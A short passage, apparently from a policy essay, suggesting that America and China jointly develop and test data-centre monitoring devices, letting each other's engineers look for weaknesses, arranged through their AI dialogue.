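America and China could start developing and testing the monitoring devices without first agreeing on a limit. Each could try them on its own data centres and let the other's engineers look for weaknesses. The AI dialogue would be a natural place to arrange this.
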